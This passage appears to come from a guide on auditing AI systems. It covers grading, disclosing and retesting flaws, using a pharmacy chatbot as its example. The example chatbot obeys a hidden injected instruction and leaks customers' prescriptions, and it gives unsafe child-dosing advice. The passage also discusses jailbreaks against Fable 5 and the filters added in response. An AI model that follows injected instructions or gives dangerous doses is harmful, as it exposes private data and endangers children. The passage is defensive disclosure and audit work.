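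Developers know things outsiders don't, such as which other safeguards would have caught the attacker. But they also have an incentive to grade flaws low, just as testers have an incentive to grade them high. Anthropic's rule that graders can't lower the initial level restrains a developer only after it has scored the axes. The most consequential choice, whether the capability gain is zero, comes before the rule applies.

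FIRST's requirement to publish a security flaw's vector along with its score would work just as well for jailbreaks, without any changes. If Anthropic and Amazon had each published four numbers with reasons, readers could have seen that they disagreed about capability gain and perhaps about nothing else. An outside body could then have ruled on that point.

### A grade for finding B

Anthropic designed the CJS scale around attackers who want help with hacking, and the Forum's criteria also concern jailbreaks. The parent in finding B who asks about a feverish child hasn't bypassed any safeguard, so capability gain and discoverability make little sense there. Finding B needs a different kind of grade, with at least four fields.

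The 12 dangerous replies are probably not equally dangerous. Suppose the pharmacists decide that ten of the doses would cause temporary symptoms, such as vomiting or drowsiness, and that two could damage a child's liver. They should define these categories before they see the replies, for the same reason that graders should note the child's age and weight before they look at the dose. If a reply is hard to categorize, they can compare replies two at a time, using the method behind CVSS 4.0.

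The assistant gave dangerous replies in 6% of the 200 attempts, with an interval of 3.5% to 10% for the ten questions tested. The two worst replies make up 1% of attempts, with a wide interval of about 0.3% to 3.6% because there are so few cases.

**People exposed.** At 50,000 such conversations a month, a rate of 1% means about 500 replies a month that could injure a child's liver, though the number could be anywhere from about 140 to 1,800. This projection again assumes that the test questions resemble real ones. Fewer children would receive the dose, because many parents will check the packet or ring a pharmacist first. If one in ten parents follows the advice, 50 children a month would receive it. An outside auditor can't observe what share of parents follow the advice, so the grade should leave that share unspecified or label it as a guess.

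**Reversibility.** Doctors can usually treat an acetaminophen overdose if they see the child early. But the first symptoms may be mild, so parents who trust the dose may wait too long. The field should therefore record whether the harm can be undone and whether anyone is likely to notice it in time.

The same fields work for finding A, which makes it possible to compare the two:

| Field | Finding A: data leak | Finding B: unsafe dosing advice |
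|---|---|---|
| Harm per case | A stranger learns which medicines a customer takes | Passing symptoms in ten of the 12 cases; possible liver damage in two |
| Frequency | 14 of 20 attempts by someone who knows the wording; unknown for customers who aren't trying | 6% of replies; 1% for the two worst |
| People exposed | Every customer with a prescription on file | Children whose parents ask, in about 50,000 conversations a month |
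| Reversibility | None once the stranger has read the record | Usually good with early treatment; poor if the parents notice late |

Stanford's *Comprehensive Cybersecurity Risk Index (CCRI)* offers a partial precedent. It scores each technical finding from 1 to 10 on severity, ease of exploitation, business impact, exposure and effort to fix, as each applies in the client's own setting. A chart shows the five scores next to the overall score. Effort to fix helps the pharmacy plan its week, but it is better left out of the grade for finding B, because a dangerous dose is no less dangerous when the flaw is hard to fix.

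Someone with 40 findings needs to rank them, but multiplying fields such as harm and frequency into a single number hides a moral choice from readers. Depending on the weights someone chose, thousands of upset stomachs can score the same as a few dead children. A simple rule that the two sides agree on before the test would be more open. For example, the rule could put a flaw in the top group if it could kill or permanently injure someone and the observed rate implies at least one such reply a month, which clearly includes Finding B.

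The rule uses the observed rate because proving that a flaw is rare takes too many queries. To prove that such replies occur less than once in 50,000 conversations, the pharmacy would need about 150,000 attempts without one, 30 times as many queries as the whole audit. If the rule required this proof, every assistant that answers medical questions would stay in the top group, and the group would no longer distinguish between them. However, a small test can easily miss a rare but deadly error, so the grade should always appear with the number of attempts.

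The pharmacy may object that parents who can't ask the assistant will guess the dose or search the web, and might do worse. This version of the baseline argument could be a good reason to keep the assistant running with a warning, but it needs evidence about what parents would do otherwise, which the audit didn't collect. Even with that evidence, the argument would belong in the decision about what to do next rather than in the severity grade, because a child's liver damage is just as serious if other parents would have guessed wrong.

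## Telling the developer and deciding when to publish

The pharmacy knows about both findings because it hired the auditor. The developer of the rented model doesn't know, and neither do the pharmacy's customers or the other companies that use the model. The auditor has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how long to wait before telling the public. Security researchers settle these questions through coordinated disclosure.

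### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Suppose the garden shop bought its order-tracking page from a software company that supplies 2,000 shops. If the shop repairs only its own copy, the other 1,999 remain open to the same database command. With the shop's consent, the tester takes the flaw to the software company, and the two sides go through five steps:

1. The tester reports the flaw, with the command, the affected version and the date on which they intend to publish.
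2. The company acknowledges the report, so the tester knows that a person has read it.
3. An engineer reproduces the flaw, checks whether it is new and grades its severity. Security teams call this step triage.
4. The company writes a patch, tests it and sends it to the shops, which then have to install it.
5. The company and the tester publish descriptions of the flaw, usually with a number from the public CVE list so that everyone can refer to the same one.

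The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers the company's side of disclosure, from receiving reports to publishing advice for users, but sets no fixed date for publication. CISA wrote a newer guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), with the US National Security Agency and partners in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The guide advises companies to publish a disclosure policy and set up a process for triage and repair, according to a summary by WaterISAC, a security group for water utilities. It also suggests using an outside coordinator, who can help if a company doesn't answer or if many companies share a flaw.

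### Why there is a deadline

The wait before publication gives shops time to install the patch before criminals learn the command. But if the wait had no limit, the software company could put off the repair for years, because repairs cost money and a secret flaw costs the company nothing until somebody exploits it. Meanwhile the shops wouldn't know to take the page offline or change suppliers. A publication date that the company can't move gives it a reason to hurry. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that outside disclosure greatly speeds up companies' patches.

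CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has long disclosed flaws by default 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline. If a patch arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install it. Both deadlines are compromises, and both organizations make exceptions.

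If a company misses the deadline, publishing exposes the shops to attack, even though the company is at fault. But if researchers always delayed publication, companies would soon stop taking deadlines seriously.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic uses its models to find vulnerabilities in other organizations' software, and reports them under a policy of its own. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter deadlines for reports sent from January 1, 2027:

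| Period | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| From report to publication, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| From report to publication, all other severities | 90 days | 45 days |
| From an unanswered report to calling in an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| From an available patch to full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| From report to publication, if attackers are already exploiting the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

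Anthropic gives two reasons. Models can now help write patches, so repairs should take less time. And if one model finds a bug, someone running another model is increasingly likely to find it too, so it may not stay secret for 90 days.

The second reason depends on how often people rediscover bugs. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone else finds a given bug, shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk of rediscovery before the deadline from 27% to 10%. If the monthly chance is 1%, the shorter deadline lowers the risk by only two percentage points. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is increasing but gives no rate.

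The argument about repair speed is weaker because writing the patch is often not the slow part. In *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026), security executive Jacob Krell says every team he has worked with had more repairs than it could complete before AI began finding more flaws. But a long wait doesn't keep users safe if attackers are faster than the company. In March the security firm Mandiant put the average delay between an exploit and the patch at seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

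Anthropic's own backlog suggests that a 30-day limit will be hard to enforce. Anthropic still holds unpublished reports of serious flaws that are past the 90-day limit, and is giving the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that the limit these flaws have already passed is three times as long as the new one. Anthropic will negotiate a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as systems in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The new limits also exclude bugs that a model found and no person has reviewed, and Zorz notes that Anthropic hasn't specified a deadline for those.

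OpenAI took the opposite approach to the same trend. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) set no fixed deadlines by default for bugs OpenAI finds in others' software, but reserved the right to publish in the public interest. OpenAI expected its models to find more complex bugs, which could take longer to fix. Individual bugs may take longer, but waiting without a deadline looks riskier if other people's models can find them too.

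### Whether the same reasons apply to models

Neither company's policy covers flaws that outsiders find in Claude or ChatGPT, but it is worth checking whether the reasons behind the policies apply to such flaws. A developer that hosts its own model can change it for everyone at once, and businesses that use the model don't have to install anything. This favors short deadlines and leaves little reason to hold back details after a fix. Delays can still occur because some deployers may be using an older version of the model. A filter that stops a jailbreak within a day may also block legitimate questions, so the developer needs some time to test it.

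The rediscovery argument is even stronger for models. Thousands of people try to jailbreak the leading ones, and many of them don't intend to report what they find. People can encounter finding B, the unsafe dosing advice, without looking for it. If the auditor keeps quiet, parents still receive dangerous replies but don't know to distrust them.

If a flaw has no known fix, the developer may be no closer to one by the 90-day deadline. The deadline can still allow time for a partial measure, such as disconnecting a tool that an attacker could misuse. The auditor should therefore ask at the start what the developer plans to do with the time. If the developer plans to do nothing, the auditor can publish a general description immediately and withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

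Disclosure deadlines make the least sense for a model whose weights are public. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, and a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working. A jailbreak prompt that is too dangerous to publish on the first day will still be too dangerous after sixty days, unless better tools have become freely available by then. The auditor can still tell the public that the safeguards are weak, which companies need to know before they build on the model.

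### Transluce's disclosure policy

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a policy written for these differences. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- it is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable;
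- malicious people could use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help;
- a specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

This covers most conventional security holes. Transluce also includes a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that expose dangerous biological or hacking abilities. The third condition is hard to apply to these, because a developer can usually block one jailbreak prompt but may not remove the weakness behind it. Nearly every jailbreak meets the condition if blocking the prompt counts as a fix, but few do if the developer has to remove the underlying weakness.

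Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before publishing it. If the system is already open to the public, Transluce then generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree on a longer period and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It can publish earlier if the developer fixes the flaw earlier. The 60-day limit is twice as long as Anthropic's new limit for serious software bugs, although a hosted model is often quicker to change.

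Transluce mostly studies behavioral flaws, such as flattery of users, manipulation, and harmful responses to people with mental health problems. Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose these flaws and whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, publication might help customers choose a safer product without helping attackers.

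Transluce considers how the developer is likely to respond, so companies with a good record get more notice than companies that ignore reports. This seems fair, but Transluce has to predict the response, and a new company has no record to judge by. More generally, a developer can't tell from the policy whether it will get two months' notice of a behavioral flaw or none. Transluce accepts this uncertainty to keep its freedom to publish.

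Transluce also lists exceptions. It may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good and redact personal details. It may also keep some test prompts secret to test later whether the developer fixed the broader problem or only the examples it was given.

Another exception allows Transluce to give no advance notice to developers that don't offer a safe harbor or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This protects the evaluator, who would otherwise be giving evidence to a company that might sue. But it can hurt users, who didn't choose the developer's legal policy and may be unprotected when the flaw becomes public. Reporting through an intermediary would often be better. CERT/CC, for instance, accepts anonymous reports and could warn the developer without identifying the researcher.

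The last exception covers confidentiality agreements that Transluce signs in return for special access. If such an agreement conflicts with the policy, Transluce promises only to try to follow the policy's spirit. A developer that wants to keep findings private could therefore offer generous access in return for a strict agreement. The best way to prevent this is to write the 60-day limit into the agreement before the work starts.

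Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, which contains minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations written by an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. Even a flexible policy is useful to developers if they can read it before agreeing to a test.

### The two findings under this policy

Finding A, the data leak, meets all three of Transluce's conditions for a security vulnerability. The auditors should tell the pharmacy first because it owns the faulty order-lookup tool. They should also tell the model's developer, since its model followed the hidden instruction, but the pharmacy can close the leak without the developer's help. It can switch off the tool within an hour and probably repair it within a week.

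The auditor could publish soon after that. Waiting the full 60 days would mainly protect the pharmacy's reputation, unless other pharmacies use the same tool and need time to install the repair. In the meantime, the pharmacy should search the tool's log for replies that contained someone else's prescription, because it may have to tell the affected customers.

Finding B doesn't meet the conditions because it involves no malicious user, so Transluce would decide case by case. A few days' notice would make sense if the cause turned out to be an outdated leaflet, which the pharmacy could simply correct. Keeping the finding secret doesn't protect anyone from an attacker, which favors early publication.

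#### Should the auditor publish finding B immediately?

There is a serious case for publishing the same day. At the observed rates, a 60-day wait would mean about 6,000 dangerous replies, of which roughly 1,000 (interval about 300 to 3,600) could injure a child's liver. Parents can protect their children before the system is repaired by checking the packet or calling a pharmacist, but only if they know they should. Publicity would also make it hard for the pharmacy to delay.

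But the pharmacy can protect more children than a news story can. Within an hour it can switch off dosing answers, so that no parent who asks that night gets a wrong dose from the system, whereas most of those parents would never see the auditor's announcement. The pharmacy should also have a chance to check the evidence. If the pharmacists had misread the leaflet, a public alarm might drive parents away from correct advice, and some would guess the dose. A deployer that learned about such a flaw from a journalist would also probably be less willing to let auditors in again.

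These arguments support a short private warning, but not a 60-day wait. The closest precedent in Anthropic's timetable is the seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Finding B involves no attackers, but the flaw may already be hurting people. The auditor could give the pharmacy one day to switch off dosing answers for children, and publish the next day if it refuses. If the pharmacy agrees, they can spend the rest of the week checking the figures together before the auditor publishes.

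The auditor should publish even if the pharmacy has fixed everything by then. A software patch removes a vulnerability, but a parent who wrote down the wrong dose may use it again the next time the child has a fever. The pharmacy could also use its chat logs to contact the parents who received dangerous replies, which would be more reliable than a public notice.

A hired auditor can do all this only if its nondisclosure agreement's exception for affected outsiders also covers public warnings about a danger to life.

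### Dangerous details in a report

A security report normally includes everything the company needs to reproduce the flaw. If the flaw is that a model explains how to make a poison, a complete report contains the recipe. The recipe may then sit in several inboxes and a ticketing system that hundreds of employees can search.

The auditor can often avoid sending the text. The report format that Longpre and colleagues designed has an optional field for the session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its logs. The auditor would send that identifier, the time, the kind of harm and the toxicologist's grade. If the developer keeps no logs, the auditor can send the prompt to a named person through an encrypted channel and leave out the reply.

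The public version needs even less detail and can give the success rate and the general kind of attack without the prompt. Transluce's policy allows the public to receive less detail than the developer. As with the toxicologist's grade, readers then have to trust a judgment they can't check, unless an independent expert reads the full file and publicly confirms the finding.

Sexual images of children need separate treatment because sending them as evidence may itself be a crime. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey by Longpre and colleagues, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this. Child-safety organizations advised sending the evidence only to the proper authorities and sending the developer a separate report that names the model and the risk but includes none of the material.

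### When several developers share a flaw

Flaws often transfer from one model to another. If a hidden instruction works on the pharmacy's model, a reworded version may well work on competing models. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others' users exposed, and that developer has little commercial reason to warn its rivals. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Transluce allows itself to notify other developers, and companies that host the affected models, if it reasonably believes a vulnerability transfers.

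Each additional company warned also creates another chance of a leak. If each has an independent 5% chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of at least one leak among ten companies is about 40%. Companies also work at different speeds, and if the fastest one announces its fix, attackers will try the same flaw on the others. The researcher therefore needs a single publication date for everyone, and somebody has to decide whether a slow company gets an extension.

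In their summary of the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center. Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report giving the system, the time, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates, and tags for setting priorities. For flaws in a model's output, they would add statistics on how often the flaws occur. The center would forward the report to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services and app makers. It would also set the delay before publication for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

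The center could reach companies that a lone researcher wouldn't know to contact, since products often don't disclose which model they use. It would also decide on extensions, instead of leaving that to a researcher who may be afraid of the developer. But whoever ran the center would have considerable power over what the public learns and when, and large developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for long delays. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) reported that the team was in talks with partners about a pilot.

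### How FLARE-AI routes a report

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form that Longpre and colleagues introduced in 2026, handles the forwarding part of that plan. They based it on their survey of reporting systems and on advice from 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The survey shows why a researcher might give up on reporting a flaw. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. The shortest form, which OpenAI uses for security bugs, has seven fields, and the longest, from the research organization MITRE, has 53. A researcher whose flaw affects several developers has to fill in several forms, giving much the same information in a different order each time. Researchers wanted fewer questions, but the people who receive their reports wanted more detail.

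FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both by asking three yes-or-no questions first. If the report involves child sexual abuse material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the authorities. The other two questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The answers sort reports into four types:

| | No harm so far | Harm has occurred |
|---|---|---|
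| **No malicious use** | Hazard (finding B as the auditor found it) | Real-world incident (finding B, if a child falls ill) |
| **Malicious use possible** | Vulnerability (finding A between test accounts) | Security incident (finding A, if a stranger reads a real record) |

The form then shows only the questions that suit the type. Six fields are mandatory, and a reporter who has more information can fill in up to 30. At the end, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the answers. If the reporter names a particular model, the list includes its developer, along with suitable coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI sends a machine-readable copy to each recipient the reporter chooses, either by email or directly into the recipient's system. A reporter who prefers to handle everything alone can download the report.

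FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default, so attackers can't steal a collection of unfixed flaws from it. But it has no staff to pursue a developer that doesn't answer or to settle a dispute over the publication date. Some of the databases on its list of recipients are public, so a reporter who sends a flaw to one could break an agreement to delay publication.

The routing list covers dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but probably not a pharmacy chain. The pharmacy can act fastest on both findings, but an uninvited researcher would still have to find the right person there without help. Longpre and colleagues have tested prototypes with security researchers, but they have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

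### The US government's clearinghouse

The United States now has a national clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle, though it is not the center that Longpre and Appel proposed. An executive order of June 2 established it to reduce duplicate scanning, check reported vulnerabilities and speed up patches, and the White House (2026) announced in July that it had begun receiving reports. Participation is voluntary. Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing platform run by the institute at Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT/CC. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA's own disclosure program continues.

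A month after the launch, experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive doubted it could handle the volume. Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed the findings in the dispute over Fable 5, said CERT/CC didn't have enough funded analysts, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. But she saw value in a clearinghouse that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected, provided the government runs it well.

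The White House describes Gold Eagle only in terms of cyber vulnerabilities. It might cover a flaw in an order-lookup tool that thousands of pharmacies use, but Finding B and a chatbot's bad advice to a suicidal user have no obvious place in it. The auditor could report such flaws to the AI Incident Database, which accepts hazards as well as incidents, but the database offers no way to negotiate a deadline with the companies responsible.

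### How disclosure fails

Many reports never get an answer, and sometimes there is nowhere to send them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure documents. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, jailbreaks 27% and hallucinations 17%. The sample left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website, as the pharmacy did. Those companies are probably even less prepared to handle reports about a model's behavior.

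Piao and colleagues also describe researchers who found that invisible characters in a text could mislead several commercial language systems. The researchers received little response, and most providers did not fix the problem at the time. An auditor can prepare for this by stating the publication date in the first message, trying a second contact after a few days, and then going to a coordinator. Anthropic's new 15-day limit seems reasonable for that last step in ordinary cases but is far too long for finding B.

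A flaw reported through a bounty program can also stay secret if the company fixes it, pays the finder and tells nobody else. Suppose a bounty hunter had reported finding A, and the pharmacy had paid on condition that the hunter never discuss it. Customers whose prescriptions had leaked would not find out, and other pharmacies could go on making the same programming mistake. Nine of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey have some route to public disclosure, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive. A company running a bounty program could promise to publish a short notice within a fixed time after each payment. If the company refuses, a researcher who wants the flaw made public should report it outside the program and give up the money.

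Other people publish first and never send a report. Longpre and colleagues write that many jailbreaks appear on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and partly blame hard-to-find reporting channels. Some people post for attention, and others have given up on the developer. Either way, attackers can see the jailbreak as soon as the developer can, and they may notice it first. A flaw that is already public needs attention sooner, but of the forms in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about public disclosure.

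The custom of telling the developer before publishing mainly suits flaws that attackers can use. If a pharmacy's AI assistant recommends a dangerous dose, a parent who posts a screenshot of it has not behaved irresponsibly, even if the pharmacy hears about it from a reporter. The post gives attackers nothing they could use, and it may warn another parent before the pharmacy would have read a private report.

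## Checking whether a fix worked

When security testers repeat an attack on a repaired system, as the garden shop's tester did with the database command, they call it a retest. A retest often takes only minutes, and if the attack fails, the tester closes the finding. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies to correct the exploitable flaws that a penetration test finds, then repeat the testing to verify the corrections.

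A careful tester also varies the command, because a hurried programmer might have blocked only the exact text in the report, and a slightly different spelling would still get through. If the site now treats everything in the box as plain text, no wording of the command will work, and anyone who reads the code can confirm this.

The auditor can close finding A, the data leak, in much the same way. The pharmacy adds the missing check to the order-lookup tool, and a programmer asks the tool directly for another account's record. The tool should refuse every time. The auditor also sends the original message another 20 times to see whether the assistant still follows the hidden instruction. If it does, the pharmacy has stopped this leak, but an attacker might use the same trick on another tool. If the pharmacy had left the tool alone and told the assistant to ignore such messages, 20 failed attacks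 would be weak evidence of a fix, because the attack could still work up to 14% of the time.

### What a fix can be for a model

Finding B, the unsafe dosing advice, is harder to fix. Suppose the pharmacy switched off dosing answers for children after the auditor's warning and now wants to turn them back on. It has several options, some of which need the developer's help:

| Fix | What it would mean for finding B | How it can fall short |
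|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer trains the model on correct replies to dosing questions | The model may improve on those examples and little else |
| New filter | A second model compares each dose with the leaflet and blocks high ones | It misses unusual wordings and blocks some correct doses |
| Changed instructions | The pharmacy tells the assistant to ask for the child's age and weight, then quote the leaflet | The model doesn't always follow instructions |
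| Corrected data | The pharmacy replaces an outdated leaflet | It helps only if the leaflet caused the error |
| Removed tool or feature | The assistant stops giving doses and links to the leaflet | Parents lose a service, and some will guess |

Changing the instructions is the cheapest option, and some evidence suggests that it helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations. The improvement can be large or small, so the auditor has to measure it.

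### How many clean attempts a claim needs

Suppose the pharmacy rewrites its instructions and the auditor asks the ten original questions 20 times each, using test accounts. None of the 200 replies is dangerous. If the rate were still 6%, the chance of getting no dangerous replies would be about 1 in 240,000, so the change almost certainly helped. But by the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, or 750 dangerous replies in a month with 50,000 conversations.

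The pharmacy wants to announce that it has cut dangerous replies by 99%. That would mean a rate of at most 0.06%, and 3 divided by 0.0006 is 5,000.

| Claimed reduction from 6% | Highest rate the claim allows | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.5% | 200 |
| 90% | 0.6% | 500 |
| 99% | 0.06% | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.006% | 50,000 |

The retest for a 99% claim would therefore be as large as the original audit. If it produced a single dangerous reply, it would need about 7,900 attempts to support the claim. After a fix that cut the rate by exactly 99%, the system would still give three dangerous replies in 5,000 attempts on average. The rate would have to fall by about 99.8% for the retest to have an even chance of finding no dangerous replies.

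These figures also assume that the original rate was exactly 6%, but the interval ran from 3.5% to 10%. If the rate was 3.5%, the claim needs about 8,600 clean attempts. The auditor also can't reach the total by asking the same ten questions 500 times each. With the correction for repeats and an r of 0.1, those 5,000 attempts would provide less evidence about parents' questions in general than 100 independent attempts.

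A percentage reduction is a poor target. A 99% cut would leave about 30 dangerous replies a month, of which perhaps five could damage a child's liver. It would be better to agree on a number of clean attempts before the pharmacy starts the repair. Otherwise, because the severity rule uses the observed rate, one clean run of any length would take finding B out of the top group. For a flaw that can injure children, 3,000 clean attempts seems a reasonable minimum. That would take six days of queries and about 50 hours of each pharmacist's time. Even then, the true rate could still be 0.1%, or 50 dangerous replies a month.

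If that is too many, the pharmacy should stop relying on the model for the dose. Ordinary code could look it up in a table that pharmacists have checked, and the assistant could display the result unchanged. A programmer could check most of this, as with the refill tool's confirmation button.

### Questions the pharmacy hasn't seen

The auditor's record of finding B contains all ten questions, so the pharmacy may end up correcting only those answers. An engineer may do this by accident if they keep adjusting the instructions until all ten answers look right.

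Before sending the record, the auditor should therefore write a second set of questions about the same medicines, with different ages, weights and wordings, and measure the failure rate on them too. Suppose this set also starts at 6%. After the fix, the original questions produce no dangerous replies in 200 attempts, but the held-back ones produce nine. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The pharmacy has fixed its answers to the reported questions but barely changed how the system answers similar ones.

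Held-back questions stop being secret once the auditor asks them, because they appear in the pharmacy's and the developer's logs. Each retest therefore needs some new ones. The auditor might give the child's weight in pounds, ask in Vietnamese, or mention a second medicine only in the fourth message.

New variants matter even more for attacks, because a good developer trains its filters on variants of its own. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic started with examples of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. The resulting filter should block far more than the reported prompts. But if the auditor generates variants in a similar way, the retest will mostly cover attacks like those in the filter's training data. Fable 5's launch in June showed that passing a test of known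 attacks is weak evidence that a system will resist new ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside partner had tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests and that none of them worked. Within days of the launch, the government had received a report from Amazon describing another method.

The pharmacy could fairly object that it can't check failures on questions it isn't allowed to read. The auditor can meet this objection by giving the pharmacy the failed questions after the retest and writing replacements. Brundage and colleagues want audits to have both criteria that the company can't game and a structured opportunity for the company to correct factual errors.

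### What the fix costs harmless users

The pharmacy could pass any retest of finding B by making the assistant refuse every dosing question. The auditor therefore also has to ask questions that the assistant should answer and compare the refusal rate with that of the original audit, which counted a missing dose as a violation.

Suppose refusals rise from 2% to 15%. In 50,000 conversations a month, 6,500 more parents would get no answer, while about 3,000 fewer would get a dangerous one. This is probably worthwhile if the refusal includes a pharmacist's phone number and someone answers at midnight, but less clearly so otherwise. The pharmacy should see both figures before it decides.

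Anthropic made a similar trade on a much larger scale. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results went to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the fix, which Anthropic announced on August 7. Staff rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless content, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology queries diverted to the less capable model fell by about 85%.

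Anthropic also verified that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. It gives no rate, so readers know roughly how much less the filter interferes but not whether it misses more of what it should catch. The diverted queries also raise a problem for auditors, because a customer whose question triggers the filter may still get an answer from a weaker model. If that happened to dosing questions, a filter meant to prevent poisonings could make finding B more common.

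### The filter Anthropic added to Fable 5

The filter that ended the dispute over Fable 5 is the best-known recent fix for a model, but there is little public evidence that it works. Anthropic trained it to stop the behavior in Amazon's report and says it blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that in a very small share of cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

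The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, their wording or a confidence interval. About 300 attempts, all blocked, would support a claim of over 99%. CyberScoop printed the figure as 99.9%, which would need about 3,000 and would mean a tenth as many attempts get through. The claim also covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how the filter handles a reworded request or a different method with the same result. A held-back set would test both.

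Someone outside Anthropic did test the filter. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald also reports that CAISI tested and approved the new ones. This is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but it is no substitute for a success rate. It is also a little odd that CAISI's reported description was the same for the safeguards before and after a repair that the government had insisted on.

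#### Legitimate requests

The reported technique consisted largely of asking the model to "fix this code", a request programmers routinely make. A filter that blocks the technique will probably block some legitimate requests too. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more.

The closest published figure predates the new filter. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News points out that this includes justified blocks. The figure is also an average over all users, so the rate among programmers could be much higher.

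Some of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to stop many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An auditor who counts every blocked harmless request as a malfunction would misread the design, although a deliberate block delays the programmer just as much as a malfunction would.

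Anthropic reported 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its programming tool, Claude Code, with Fable 5.1, released on September 1, according to The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*. This doesn't mean the filter became 60% more accurate, because Anthropic had also changed what it wanted to block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some of what Amazon's researchers obtained by a workaround in June was allowed by September. An auditor who retested using the June criterion might conclude that the fix had failed, even though Anthropic had since decided to allow the behavior.

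### How long a result lasts

Payment-card rules require an external penetration test at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications, as reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*. Service providers that isolate card data from their other networks must test the isolation controls more often, every six months and after any change to them, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*.

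Yearly testing is far too infrequent for a rented model. If the pharmacy had built its assistant on Fable, the cybersecurity filter would have changed on July 1, the biology filter on August 7, and the model on September 1 and again on November 9, when Anthropic released the version described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The August change could have altered the answers to ordinary health questions even if the pharmacy had changed nothing. Renting a fixed version of the model, where the developer offers one, would help, but the filters around it may still change.

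Testing after every significant change is a better rule, but it works only if the company knows about the change. The garden shop knows when it installs a new web server, but a developer may adjust a filter without telling its customers. Even in payment security, people have to judge what counts as significant. GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing* notes that an older version of the standard gave examples, such as an operating system upgrade, and that version 4.0 dropped them.

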